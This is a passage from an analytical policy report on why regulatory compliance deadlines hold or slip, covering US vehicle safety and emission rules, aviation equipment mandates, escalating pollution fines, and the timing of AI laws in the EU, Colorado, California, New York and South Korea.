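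In September 2013, safety groups and two parents asked a federal appeals court in New York to order the department to act. NHTSA issued the rule the day before the judges were due to hear the case. The lawsuit probably sped up the rule's release, but perhaps by only about nine months, because LaHood had already promised a rule by January 2015. Carmakers then had two years before a tenth of their new vehicles had to comply, and four years before all of them did.

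The delay probably led to fewer deaths than the table suggests. Buyers liked cameras, and NHTSA expected nearly three-quarters of new vehicles to have them by 2018 even without a rule. It estimated that the rule itself would save only 13 to 15 lives a year. The technology was plainly ready, so the government was responsible for this delay. The requirement remains in force in late 2026.

The impaired-driving rule is much harder to write. Congress wanted every new car to detect a drunk or otherwise impaired driver without the driver having to do anything, and then to prevent or limit driving. NHTSA began with a request for information in January 2024. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), NHTSA's report to Congress on why it had missed the date, describes a review of 331 detection technologies. No product on the market could measure a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol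 impairment at the wheel. The agency's research programme with carmakers expected to have a suitable breath sensor ready to license by the end of 2025.

In February 2026 the sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The agency also worried about false alarms, warning that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. That range looks low, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year and one error in every thousand would come to 227 million, but it might fit the first years, when few cars would have the system. NHTSA knew of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9 per cent.

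The way Congress wrote the law makes these serious obstacles harder to overcome. The rule must satisfy the older vehicle-safety statute, which requires standards to be practicable and tests to be objective. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but the agency cannot do some of the research for a test procedure because no production car has a suitable sensor. Carmakers have little reason to install an expensive sensor before the test exists, because the sensor may fail it. Congress avoided this kind of deadlock in 1970 by putting the 90 per cent emission cut in the statute itself.

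A lawsuit would face difficulties that the camera case did not. The 2021 law allows up to three more years, until November 2027, if the secretary determines that a standard cannot yet meet the older statute's requirements. Courts can also give an agency more time when a deadline is technologically impossible to meet. If the rule came out in November 2027, carmakers would still have two to three years to comply.

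The estimate of 9,400 lives comes from the insurance industry's research institute, and Congress cited it in the law. It assumes that nearly every car on the road has a working system, which would take decades. Deaths in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit fell to 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). Even so, a technology that prevented only a tenth of them would save many more people than cameras do.

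Opponents, who call the technology a "kill switch", have tried to end the requirement in Congress. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule (Hoodline, 2026, *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan*). Representative Scott Perry introduced a repeal bill that summer (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). By late October NHTSA had still not issued any regulations (Fix, 2026, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*).

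### Too many deadlines, too little money

Agencies can fairly reply that legislators tend to set deadlines without providing enough money to meet them. In an extreme case described by Mastrodimos, Congress gave the nuclear regulator three years to decide on a licence for a waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the energy department had about $25 million left for an application process that it expected to cost $14 million a month.

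NHTSA has a milder version of this problem. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), and Congress gave it $23 million less than the reduced budget the president had requested. Lawmakers had told NHTSA to prioritise the impaired-driving rule in the spending agreement for 2023, but an agency with a fixed staff can do that only by delaying other work. This trade-off also weakens the argument that agencies could meet every deadline because they meet most court deadlines, since they may be moving people from rules that nobody has sued over.

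But a lack of money does not fully explain the missed deadlines. Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022, well before the recent cuts, the agency had finished only six, all late. The number of deadlines does not fully explain the misses either. Atherley found that agencies met more than 70 per cent of the 188 deadlines that fell in 2000 but less than 35 per cent of the 180 that fell in 2011, when many came from complex new laws on banking and health insurance.

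Some agencies also seem to delay on purpose. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter studied more than 11,000 rules and found that agencies slow down when the president, Congress or the courts are likely to oppose them. The complexity of the rules did not explain this. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, found no evidence that compulsory procedures systematically hold agencies back. A missed deadline could therefore mean too few engineers, a wait for political opposition to ease or a sensor that does not work, and each needs a different remedy.

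Even after an agency finishes a rule, it can postpone the compliance date. In 2024 NHTSA completed a rule requiring better automatic emergency braking in new cars from September 2029. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency moved in November 2026 to postpone that date to September 2031. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, while a road-safety group called the delay unnecessary. A count of late rules would not include this postponement, because the agency had already published the rule.

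## Deadlines that held, and measured effects of enforcement

Most deadlines in the previous sections are well known because they slipped, and missed deadlines alone can't show why dates slip. Railways had trouble finding suppliers, for example, but suppliers may be just as scarce before deadlines that hold. Two American mandates whose dates largely held provide a comparison.

### Aircraft that broadcast their position

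ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position to air traffic controllers, who would otherwise depend on radar. In May 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it in most busy US airspace from 1 January 2020, which gave owners almost ten years to prepare. The FAA finished its own part, a basic network of ground stations, by 2014.

The FAA's notice *No Kidding* told aircraft owners, with 21 months left, that the January 2020 deadline for installing ADS-B Out was firm. Railways had heard similar warnings before 2015, so a stern notice is weak evidence of resolve. The FAA's response to the airlines is stronger evidence. The airlines wanted five more years because they could not get improved GPS receivers in time for aircraft they had equipped early, according to AVweb's *2020 ADS-B Deadline Firm For GA*. The FAA let them use older receivers until 2025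 but still required them to install ADS-B Out by the original deadline. It planned no similar relief for private aircraft, because their owners already had plenty of suitable products available.

Installation capacity was a problem. At one point more than 100,000 private aircraft still needed the equipment and only about 700 repair shops could fit it, according to Flying's *Why You Need to Schedule Your ADS-B Installation Today*. Some owners were waiting for lower prices or bigger rebates. The FAA offered a $500 rebate for small aircraft, but its figures show 20,000 reservations over two rounds, too few to explain why the date held. The FAA and the industry also ran a joint working group, which had spent six years removing obstacles by its last meeting before the deadline, according to EAA (2019), an association of private pilots.

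The exceptions were narrow. Gliders, balloons and other aircraft without electrical systems were exempt, as were aircraft that stayed out of controlled airspace. The 2010 rule also let controllers authorise occasional flights by unequipped aircraft. In April the FAA explained how it would use that power (FAA, 2019). Anyone who flew one without permission would be presumed to have broken the rules, according to AEA's *FAA makes clear statement on non-compliant aircraft*.

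The FAA and NBAA, which represents business aviation, warned in a joint letter that owners who missed the date could keep flying, but not into the largest metropolitan areas, and would have to use lower, less efficient altitudes. The penalty fell almost entirely on the late owners. Controllers could refuse entry to an unequipped business jet without stranding commuters or cutting off a city's supply of water-treatment chemicals.

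Not everyone complied on time. NBAA (2020) reported that by June 2020 the FAA had identified another 21,175 aircraft equipped since the start of the year. Some of their owners may have stayed out of busy airspace until they had the equipment. The share of all aircraft with the equipment is also a poor measure of compliance, because many owners never needed it. The deadline held in the sense that the duty began on time and the FAA did not lift it.

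### Cleaner fuel before cleaner trucks

In 1998, before the second mandate, EPA accused seven makers of heavy diesel engines of programming the engines to pass its laboratory test while emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the motorway, where the settings saved fuel. Critics replied that the engines had passed the only test EPA had written, which imitated city driving. The companies settled for about $1 billion in total, and most agreed to meet the limits planned for 2004 models by October 2002. That made the second mandate a smaller step and gave engine makers a recent reason to think EPA would enforce its rules.

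EPA adopted that next step in December 2000. It cut the soot limit by 90 per cent for all 2007 models. The new nitrogen oxide limit, 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour (a measure of the engine's work), applied to half of each maker's engines from 2007 and to all of them from 2010. Makers could average across their engines, and until 2010 most sold engines with emissions about halfway between the old limit and the new one. They therefore had nine years to meet the hardest target.

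Sulphur in diesel fuel damages the devices that clean the exhaust, much as lead in petrol had damaged catalysts in the 1970s. EPA required refiners to start making fuel with 97 per cent less sulphur in June 2006, months before the first engines needed it. EPA extended the deadline for filling stations by about six weeks, to mid-October, but did not change the deadline for engines.

EPA published progress reviews in 2002 and 2004, and a panel that included refiners, engine makers and environmental groups reported in 2002 that work was going well. Reviews alone probably don't keep a deadline from slipping, since GAO reviewed positive train control repeatedly and its deadline still slipped. But EPA's reviews covered the fuel as well as the engines, so an engine maker would have struggled to claim in 2006 that the refiners were unexpectedly late.

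### Paying to stay on the market

In 1977 Congress worried that a strict standard for heavy engines could force a "technological laggard" out of business, so it let EPA offer non-conformance penalties, which are payments that allow a company to sell engines that miss the limit. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later Heavy-Duty Highway* (2026), the draft technical document for its latest proposal, explains how these penalties work.

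EPA can offer the payments only if the standard is new or has become harder to meet, meeting it takes substantial work, and some company is likely to miss it for technological reasons. High cost alone does not count as a technological reason. To use this option, a company tests engines from its production line, and the results set both its charge and the emission level its engines must not exceed on the road. No company can pay to sell engines whose emissions exceed a fixed upper limit.

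The charge rises the further an engine's emissions exceed the standard. For an engine at the upper limit, it is based on what a company with unusually high costs would spend to comply, so most companies should find it cheaper to comply. The charge also increases over time, which stops companies from treating it as a permanent licence to exceed the standard. It protects companies that were ready on time by taking away the money their late rivals saved.

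Caterpillar used the payment option after October 2002, when several competitors had compliant engines and it did not. EPA had set the upper limit for the largest engines at 6.0 grams, above the previous standard of 4.0, because the 1998 settlements had temporarily allowed some companies to exceed that standard. That upper limit was lenient, but the payment option meant EPA did not have to postpone the new limits for companies that were ready.

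After 2010, Navistar tried to meet the final nitrogen oxide limit without the urea-based system its competitors used, and it relied on emission credits to make up the difference. The credits were running out by January 2012, when EPA rushed out a rule that let Navistar sell engines over the limit if it paid a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Competitors that had invested in the urea system sued, and in June the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because EPA had skipped public consultation. Navistar announced in July that it would adopt its competitors' technology. EPA's replacement rule in September roughly doubled the maximum penalty, to $3,775.

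This is one of the clearest real-world examples of the rivalry in Puller's model. The companies that were ready defended the limit in court because they could win customers from Navistar. The railways had no such reason to defend the 2015 deadline.

### The 2027 limits

In December 2022 EPA cut its nitrogen oxide limit again, from 200 to 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour, starting with 2027 models. In August 2025 the trucking associations asked for a delay until 2031, according to CCJ's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*. EPA kept the 2027 start and the 35-milligram limit, but in July 2026 it proposed to weaken much of the rest of the rule.

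The standards also require engines to stay clean for longer, about 50 per cent more miles for the largest ones. EPA proposed to postpone that requirement until 2030. The proposal would cut the warranty on emission equipment from 450,000 miles to 100,000, according to Transport Topics' *EPA proposes cost-saving revision to 2027 truck emission rule*, and would let manufacturers make non-conformance payments from the first year. Trucks would no longer have to slow down when the system that feeds urea into the exhaust fails, although drivers would still get a warning.

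Lee Zeldin, EPA's administrator, said that manufacturers, suppliers and truckers had warned that they could not meet the requirements in time. His agency's technical document lists five manufacturers that had announced engines emitting 50 milligrams or less: Cummins, Detroit Diesel, International, PACCAR and Volvo. This makes it hard to accept a general claim that the technology isn't ready. The list does not prove that every company could meet the whole rule, because some of the announcements concern engines for California and 50 milligrams is still above the new limit. Zeldin's claim is more plausible for the longer warranty and durability requirements, which depend on how the equipment ages.

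According to EPA's fact sheet, the proposal would keep almost 90 per cent of the original rule's nitrogen oxide reductions in 2055 and save buyers up to $6,000 a truck. We can infer little from that 2055 figure about pollution from trucks sold in the first few years. NRDC (2026) and other environmental groups argue that the changes would deeply undermine the rule. States and cities made a similar objection in comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), and added that EPA had not evaluated the harm to air quality and health.

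The proposed payments could also put companies that comply early at a disadvantage. EPA put the average cost of compliance for medium-sized truck engines at $3,683, based on the equipment it had assumed in 2022. Some manufacturers chose electric exhaust heaters instead, and EPA's alternative estimate for those is $4,341. If that estimate is right, a company that installed heaters could spend about $660 more per engine than the average used to set its late rival's charge. EPA asked for comments on the higher figure but did not base its proposal on it, because it had only one public source for the cost of heaters.

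Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reported that truck fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November 2026, weeks before the new model year. Manufacturers were split over how to proceed, according to FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026). Even if the January date holds, companies have spent the last months before it without knowing what their engines must do. The 2007 standards had succeeded, but a change of government still disrupted the standards that followed them.

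### Fines that grow with each violation

Non-conformance payments increase with the size of the miss. EPA also considers a plant's record when it enforces rules against factories and power stations. A plant that breaks an air-pollution rule is classed as a violator and can expect more inspections. After a serious or repeated violation, officials can class it as a high-priority violator, which brings still more inspections and much higher fines until it has fixed every outstanding problem. One Texas refinery entered that status after a leak in 2011 and paid double the usual fine for another release in 2012. It left the status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

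Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this escalation. They used quarterly records of inspections, violations, fines and investments for 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors, from 2007 to 2013. Plants were compliant in about 96 per cent of the records. They invested in pollution control in 4.9 per cent of their quarters as ordinary violators and 17.5 per cent of their quarters as high-priority violators.

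High-priority violators also have worse problems to fix, so that difference does not show that the status caused the investment. The economists therefore built a model in which a plant decides each quarter whether to invest now or risk more inspections and fines later. They took the regulator's behaviour from the records and estimated the investment and enforcement costs that best explained the plants' choices, allowing those costs to differ between plants. Then they simulated how the same plants would respond to other schedules of fines.

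| Schedule of fines | Average fine per plant per quarter | Average pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, rising with the plant's status | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same for all violators, with average fines unchanged | $320 | $4.0 million |
| Same for all violators, with damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Actual, but doubled for high-priority violators | About $360 | $1.48 million |
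| Equal to the extra pollution damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

In the model, without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be about six times as high to keep damage the same. Escalation works because plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, and the threat of the next step leads many of the others to fix theirs. Doubling the top fines reduces damage by only about 3 per cent. A regulator may therefore gain more from credible escalation than from a very high maximum fine.

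These percentages come from simulations, so their exact values deserve caution. The schedules without escalation also remove the other drawbacks of high-priority status, such as unwelcome publicity, so the 164 per cent reflects more than the effect of fines. The researchers had emissions data only for certain years and could not see small improvements to a plant's processes. They also kept inspection policy fixed, although a real agency might change it. Most importantly for deadlines, the study examined compliance with existing limits, which most plants could already meet, so it does not show whether rising fines would speed up the invention of a new device.

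Graduated penalties are easier to use than a shutdown. Blundell and colleagues note that bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure all limit EPA's fines, and that closing plants over small violations would erode support for the law. An official can double a refinery's fine without putting anyone out of work. The government therefore has less reason to back down, as Kleit's model suggests, and each fine it collects makes the threat of the next one more believable. The Federal Railroad Administration also fined railways for missing yearly targets after the 2015 extension.

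The weakness of such a charge is that a company may prefer to keep paying it. If the charge never rises, or is less than the cost of compliance, the company can buy more time.

### How the held dates differed

| Mandate | Time to first date | Government's own part | Consequence of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B Out (held) | Nearly 10 years | Ground stations working by 2014 | No access to busy airspace |
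| Diesel limits from 2007 (held) | 6 years, and 9 for the full nitrogen oxide limit | Cleaner fuel on sale from 2006 | Lost sales, or a payment where EPA offered one |
| 1975 car limits (slipped) | Less than 4 years | Limits set in 1971; suitable petrol required by July 1974 | No sales of models that failed |
| Airbags (slipped) | About 3 years | Test procedure rejected in court in 1972 | No sales of models that failed |
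| Positive train control (slipped) | 7 years | Slow approval of radio poles | Daily fines, and no legal way to run trains |

More time probably helped, but it doesn't distinguish the deadlines that held from those that slipped, because railways had longer before their first deadline than diesel makers did. The harm that enforcement would do to other people distinguishes them better. That harm was small for aircraft, and for diesel engines EPA could limit it with a payment when one company fell behind. Aircraft owners could also comply without waiting for anyone else's equipment, whereas a railway depended on neighbouring railways.

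One of the two dates, for ADS-B Out, held partly because the task was easy. Suppliers had working products years before the deadline, and equipping a small aircraft typically cost a few thousand dollars. But easy tasks don't always get done on time. In 1976 Coleman suspended the rule on passive restraints even though he thought they were feasible and affordable, and the rule on reversing cameras came out three years late although carmakers were already selling them.

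Diesel engines fit the sceptic's explanation less well. In 2000 no manufacturer was selling a heavy truck engine that met the 2010 nitrogen oxide limit, and the equipment eventually added thousands of dollars to the price of a truck. The technology matured during the nine years the rule allowed. Companies may have developed it because they believed the deadline would hold, or EPA may have chosen a target that engineers were likely to reach anyway, and two successes are too few to tell.

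Some rules are also more worth enforcing than others. EPA estimated in 2000 that by 2030 its diesel programme would produce about $70 billion a year in benefits for about $4 billion in costs. The rail regulator's estimates put the costs of positive train control far above its safety benefits. A government that doubts a rule is worth its cost has a good reason to postpone it, and firms that read the same estimates may expect it to do so.

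## AI compliance dates so far

The EU's AI Act is a useful case because lawmakers let some of its duties start on time and postponed others. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists most of the dates below.

| Duty or power | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
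| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Held |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Held |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Held |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Held, with four more months to mark the output of existing systems |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
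| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| National test programmes for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

A general-purpose model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. The transparency duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The law firm COBALT reminded companies that these duties still applied from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also warned against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

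The national test programmes, known as regulatory sandboxes, are a duty on governments, so member states gave themselves an extra year as well.

### Standards that missed their dates

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the high-risk standards. They had until April 2025, which would have left companies about 16 months to use the standards before August 2026. But in April 2025 the two bodies said the work would extend into 2026, according to Euronews (2025).

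In June 2025, the European Commission replaced its earlier request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Official accounts of the new deadline differ. The Parliament's researchers give August 2025 and record that the standards bodies missed it. The committee writing the standards gave August 2026 in slides for member states, which the Council of the European Union published as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Even by August 2026, the bodies had published only one of the standards.

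In its slides, the committee attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of writing the first standards of their kind, the time needed to reach agreement, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Participants came from more than 20 countries and included companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities. By September 2025, the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026, around or after the date when companies were supposed to be following them.

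In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the usual working groups commented on them, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public consultation on a draft went well, the two bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

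Several key people in the process opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). American agencies make a similar trade-off when they meet a deadline by issuing a rule before the public has commented. A faster standard may help companies plan, but if the comments reveal a serious flaw, companies may have to redo work when the next version appears.

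The first finished standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains an AI system. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies could rely on the standard for a presumption of compliance from 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

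The other standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias, were still under development later that month. A recruitment-software company could therefore follow an official standard for its internal procedures, but not yet for checking whether its product treated applicants fairly.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the EU's AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because companies help write the standards, and delays to those standards later justified giving companies more time. The public record contains no evidence that any company slowed the work deliberately, but outsiders would struggle to tell if one had.

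### From a moving date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The duties would apply to listed uses six months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply, and to AI in regulated products 12 months after that decision. Without a decision, they would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Commission slides circulated by the Council of the European Union.

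Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and turned the two outer limits into fixed dates. This gave companies dates to plan for, but it may have lengthened the delay. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, as the two bodies hoped, and the Commission had approved them immediately, the duties would have started around the middle and end of 2027, about five and seven months before the fixed dates. The actual difference is probably smaller, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

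The trigger could also have rewarded the foot-dragging that Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné warned about, because companies' own experts sat on the committees that determined readiness. The outer limits would have capped what companies could gain from delay.

The European Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It described the amendments as technical, found no policy options worth comparing, and estimated that the whole package might save €297 million to €433 million.

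The EU could instead have kept the August 2026 date and suspended fines for a year, as it had done for general-purpose models. A requirement that starts in December 2027 does not protect a person whose job application an AI system rejects earlier that year. The Commission nevertheless said it did not expect its proposal to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they covered would stay the same.

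The amendment took eight months to pass. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, and they reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

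For most of that time, companies had to prepare for a legal deadline that the Commission had already asked lawmakers to move. Kleit's model predicts that companies would invest little early on in that situation.

### Letters for and against delay

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on time in August, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk ones.

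Late standards cannot fully explain that change of mind, since the Commission already knew in April that they would be late. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) reported that month that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions". One was already in the Act, which lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if standards are late. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance. When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they listed common specifications among the things still delayed.

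In November 2025 more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws, which included the AI amendment. They argued that the plan would weaken people's rights, though officials presented it as technical tidying. Their objection is strongest for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, where a faulty system can harm people who never chose to use it.

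The law professor Raposo (2026) criticised the amendment from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. If she is right, companies will face the same problems in December 2027.

Her description fits the listed uses better than it fits products. The European Union took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, with equivalent requirements to follow under separate machinery rules. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency counts only if its failure would endanger people or property. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where existing product laws give enough protection that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.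 A company selling recruitment software, one of the listed uses, got much less, mainly an extra 16 months to meet largely the same requirements.

Negotiators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted to end the duty to register certain systems used in sensitive areas that their developers consider low-risk. The final law kept registration but shortened the form. The Commission had also wanted to move the duty to train staff about AI from companies to governments, but the final law kept a milder version of it for companies.

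### Why only the high-risk dates moved

Unfinished government work is the best explanation for the European delay. The standards and national supervisors were not ready on time, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Developers could still have complied without this help, because following a standard is voluntary, but they would have had to interpret the law themselves and risk a regulator disagreeing later.

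The duties for general-purpose models are a difficult counterexample, because a late official document was not enough to move their start date. The Commission had not requested standards for these duties by October 2026. Companies relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

Those duties were also easier to start because they cover far fewer companies than the high-risk rules do, a single body (the Commission's AI Office) supervises them, and companies had a year before they could be fined. The high-risk duties needed national authorities in 27 countries and, for some systems, outside assessors.

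Lobbying probably influenced the timing, though the companies got only part of what they had asked for. The Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive, and competitiveness was also the companies' main argument. But the postponed duties were mostly those that depended on missing standards and national authorities, so lobbying does not seem to be the only reason for the delay. Internal records of officials' discussions between July and November 2025 would help show how much each reason mattered.

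Technical difficulty explains less of the delay. Lawmakers did not justify the delay by claiming that companies were unable to meet the high-risk duties, which include documentation, data quality, human oversight and robustness. A company can already document its training data, but it is harder to show that a system is robust when engineers have not agreed on a test. The missing standards were therefore partly a technical problem.

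Weak enforcement is the hardest explanation to check. A country without a supervisor could not have fined anyone in August 2026, and companies knew this. But no European auditor has published company-by-company figures on preparation and spending for AI, as GAO did for positive train control. Without such figures, no one can tell how many developers were nearly ready and how many had waited for an extension.

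Enforcement has started slowly for the deadlines that were not postponed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter in which three AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies report about themselves.

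Meeting the new high-risk dates depends on more official work. A draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and some users of high-risk systems must make that assessment from December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Under the amending law, the Commission is to have its support measures ready "in due time", but companies' deadlines do not move automatically if the Commission is late.

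### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado delayed its AI law twice and then kept only part of it. The 2024 law covered AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis had doubts from the beginning and asked legislators to improve the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They met in a special session in August 2025, failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

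| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact and review it every year | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that an automated system is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes |
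| Let people correct data and seek human review | Yes | Yes |

The removed duties required companies to look for problems before anyone complained. The remaining ones mostly help people challenge decisions they already know about. A rejected applicant may learn why a system turned her down, but she cannot easily find out whether it rejects women more often than men. Discrimination law still applies, but she would need evidence, which the old law's assessments might have provided.

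Federal pressure on Colorado grew between the first delay of its AI law and the law's replacement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law by name and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued Colorado, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement later that month, and legislators replaced the law in May.

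This pressure may have hastened the replacement, but it cannot explain the first delay, which came months before the order. Technology companies were already lobbying against the law before then, and the governor shared many of their concerns. Technical readiness explains little, because most of the abandoned duties required assessments and procedures rather than a new invention. Companies also weren't waiting for an essential government rule. The 2024 law allowed the attorney general to write detailed rules, but the duties did not depend on them.

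By April 2026, companies had good reason to doubt that Colorado would enforce the June date. But the term "time inconsistency" doesn't quite fit what happened, because the people who could change the law no longer agreed with much of it.

The new date, 1 January 2027, is less than a month away. The narrower law requires less of companies, so the date should be easier to keep, even if the attorney general issues the rules late.

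### Safety plans, from promise to law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

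More than half of the signatories published a framework, although no regulator could fine those that didn't. Several frameworks appeared only days before the Paris summit, which suggests that a public date had some effect. But companies could meet the promise with documents that varied widely in quality. xAI published a draft on time and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took about six.

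The simplest explanation for the missing frameworks is that companies faced no consequences for not having one, although some signatories may have thought their models were not powerful enough to need one. Technical limits are unlikely to explain the gaps, since a company can describe its safety plans even if its tests are imperfect. Companies also did not need a government standard to write a framework.

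California made a similar promise compulsory for the largest developers of frontier models, which are the most powerful general-purpose models. Its law requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Companies had only three months to prepare, much less than the EU gave developers of high-risk systems, but the law took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

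The short notice worked largely because several of the companies already had frameworks. The law also let developers decide much of what went into the frameworks, so nobody had to wait for a technical standard. This case is therefore weak evidence that three months would be enough for a more demanding duty, such as passing an independent safety test.

New York postponed its start date before the law was final. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models and was due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the duties closer to California's.

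Companies had already shown in California that they could meet similar duties, so technical readiness is a poor explanation for New York's later start. The technology industry had lobbied against the bill, and the changes gave companies more time and smaller fines. But matching California's law also spares companies from writing two sets of documents, and New York needed time to set up an office to oversee the Act.

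### Other ways to soften a date

California also postponed a 2024 law on identifying AI-generated content. It required large providers of generative AI to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden markers in images, video and audio. In October 2025 the state moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's transparency duties. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

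Unlike Colorado, California used the delay to widen the law. The common date also let companies build one marking system for both markets, so convenience for industry was at least part of the reason for the delay. But lobbying for less regulation does not easily explain the added duties. Hidden markers also posed a technical problem, because other software could strip them out and platforms needed a shared way to read them.

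South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Its duties include labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of AI in sensitive uses. To give companies time to learn the rules, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, except perhaps in unusually serious cases. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

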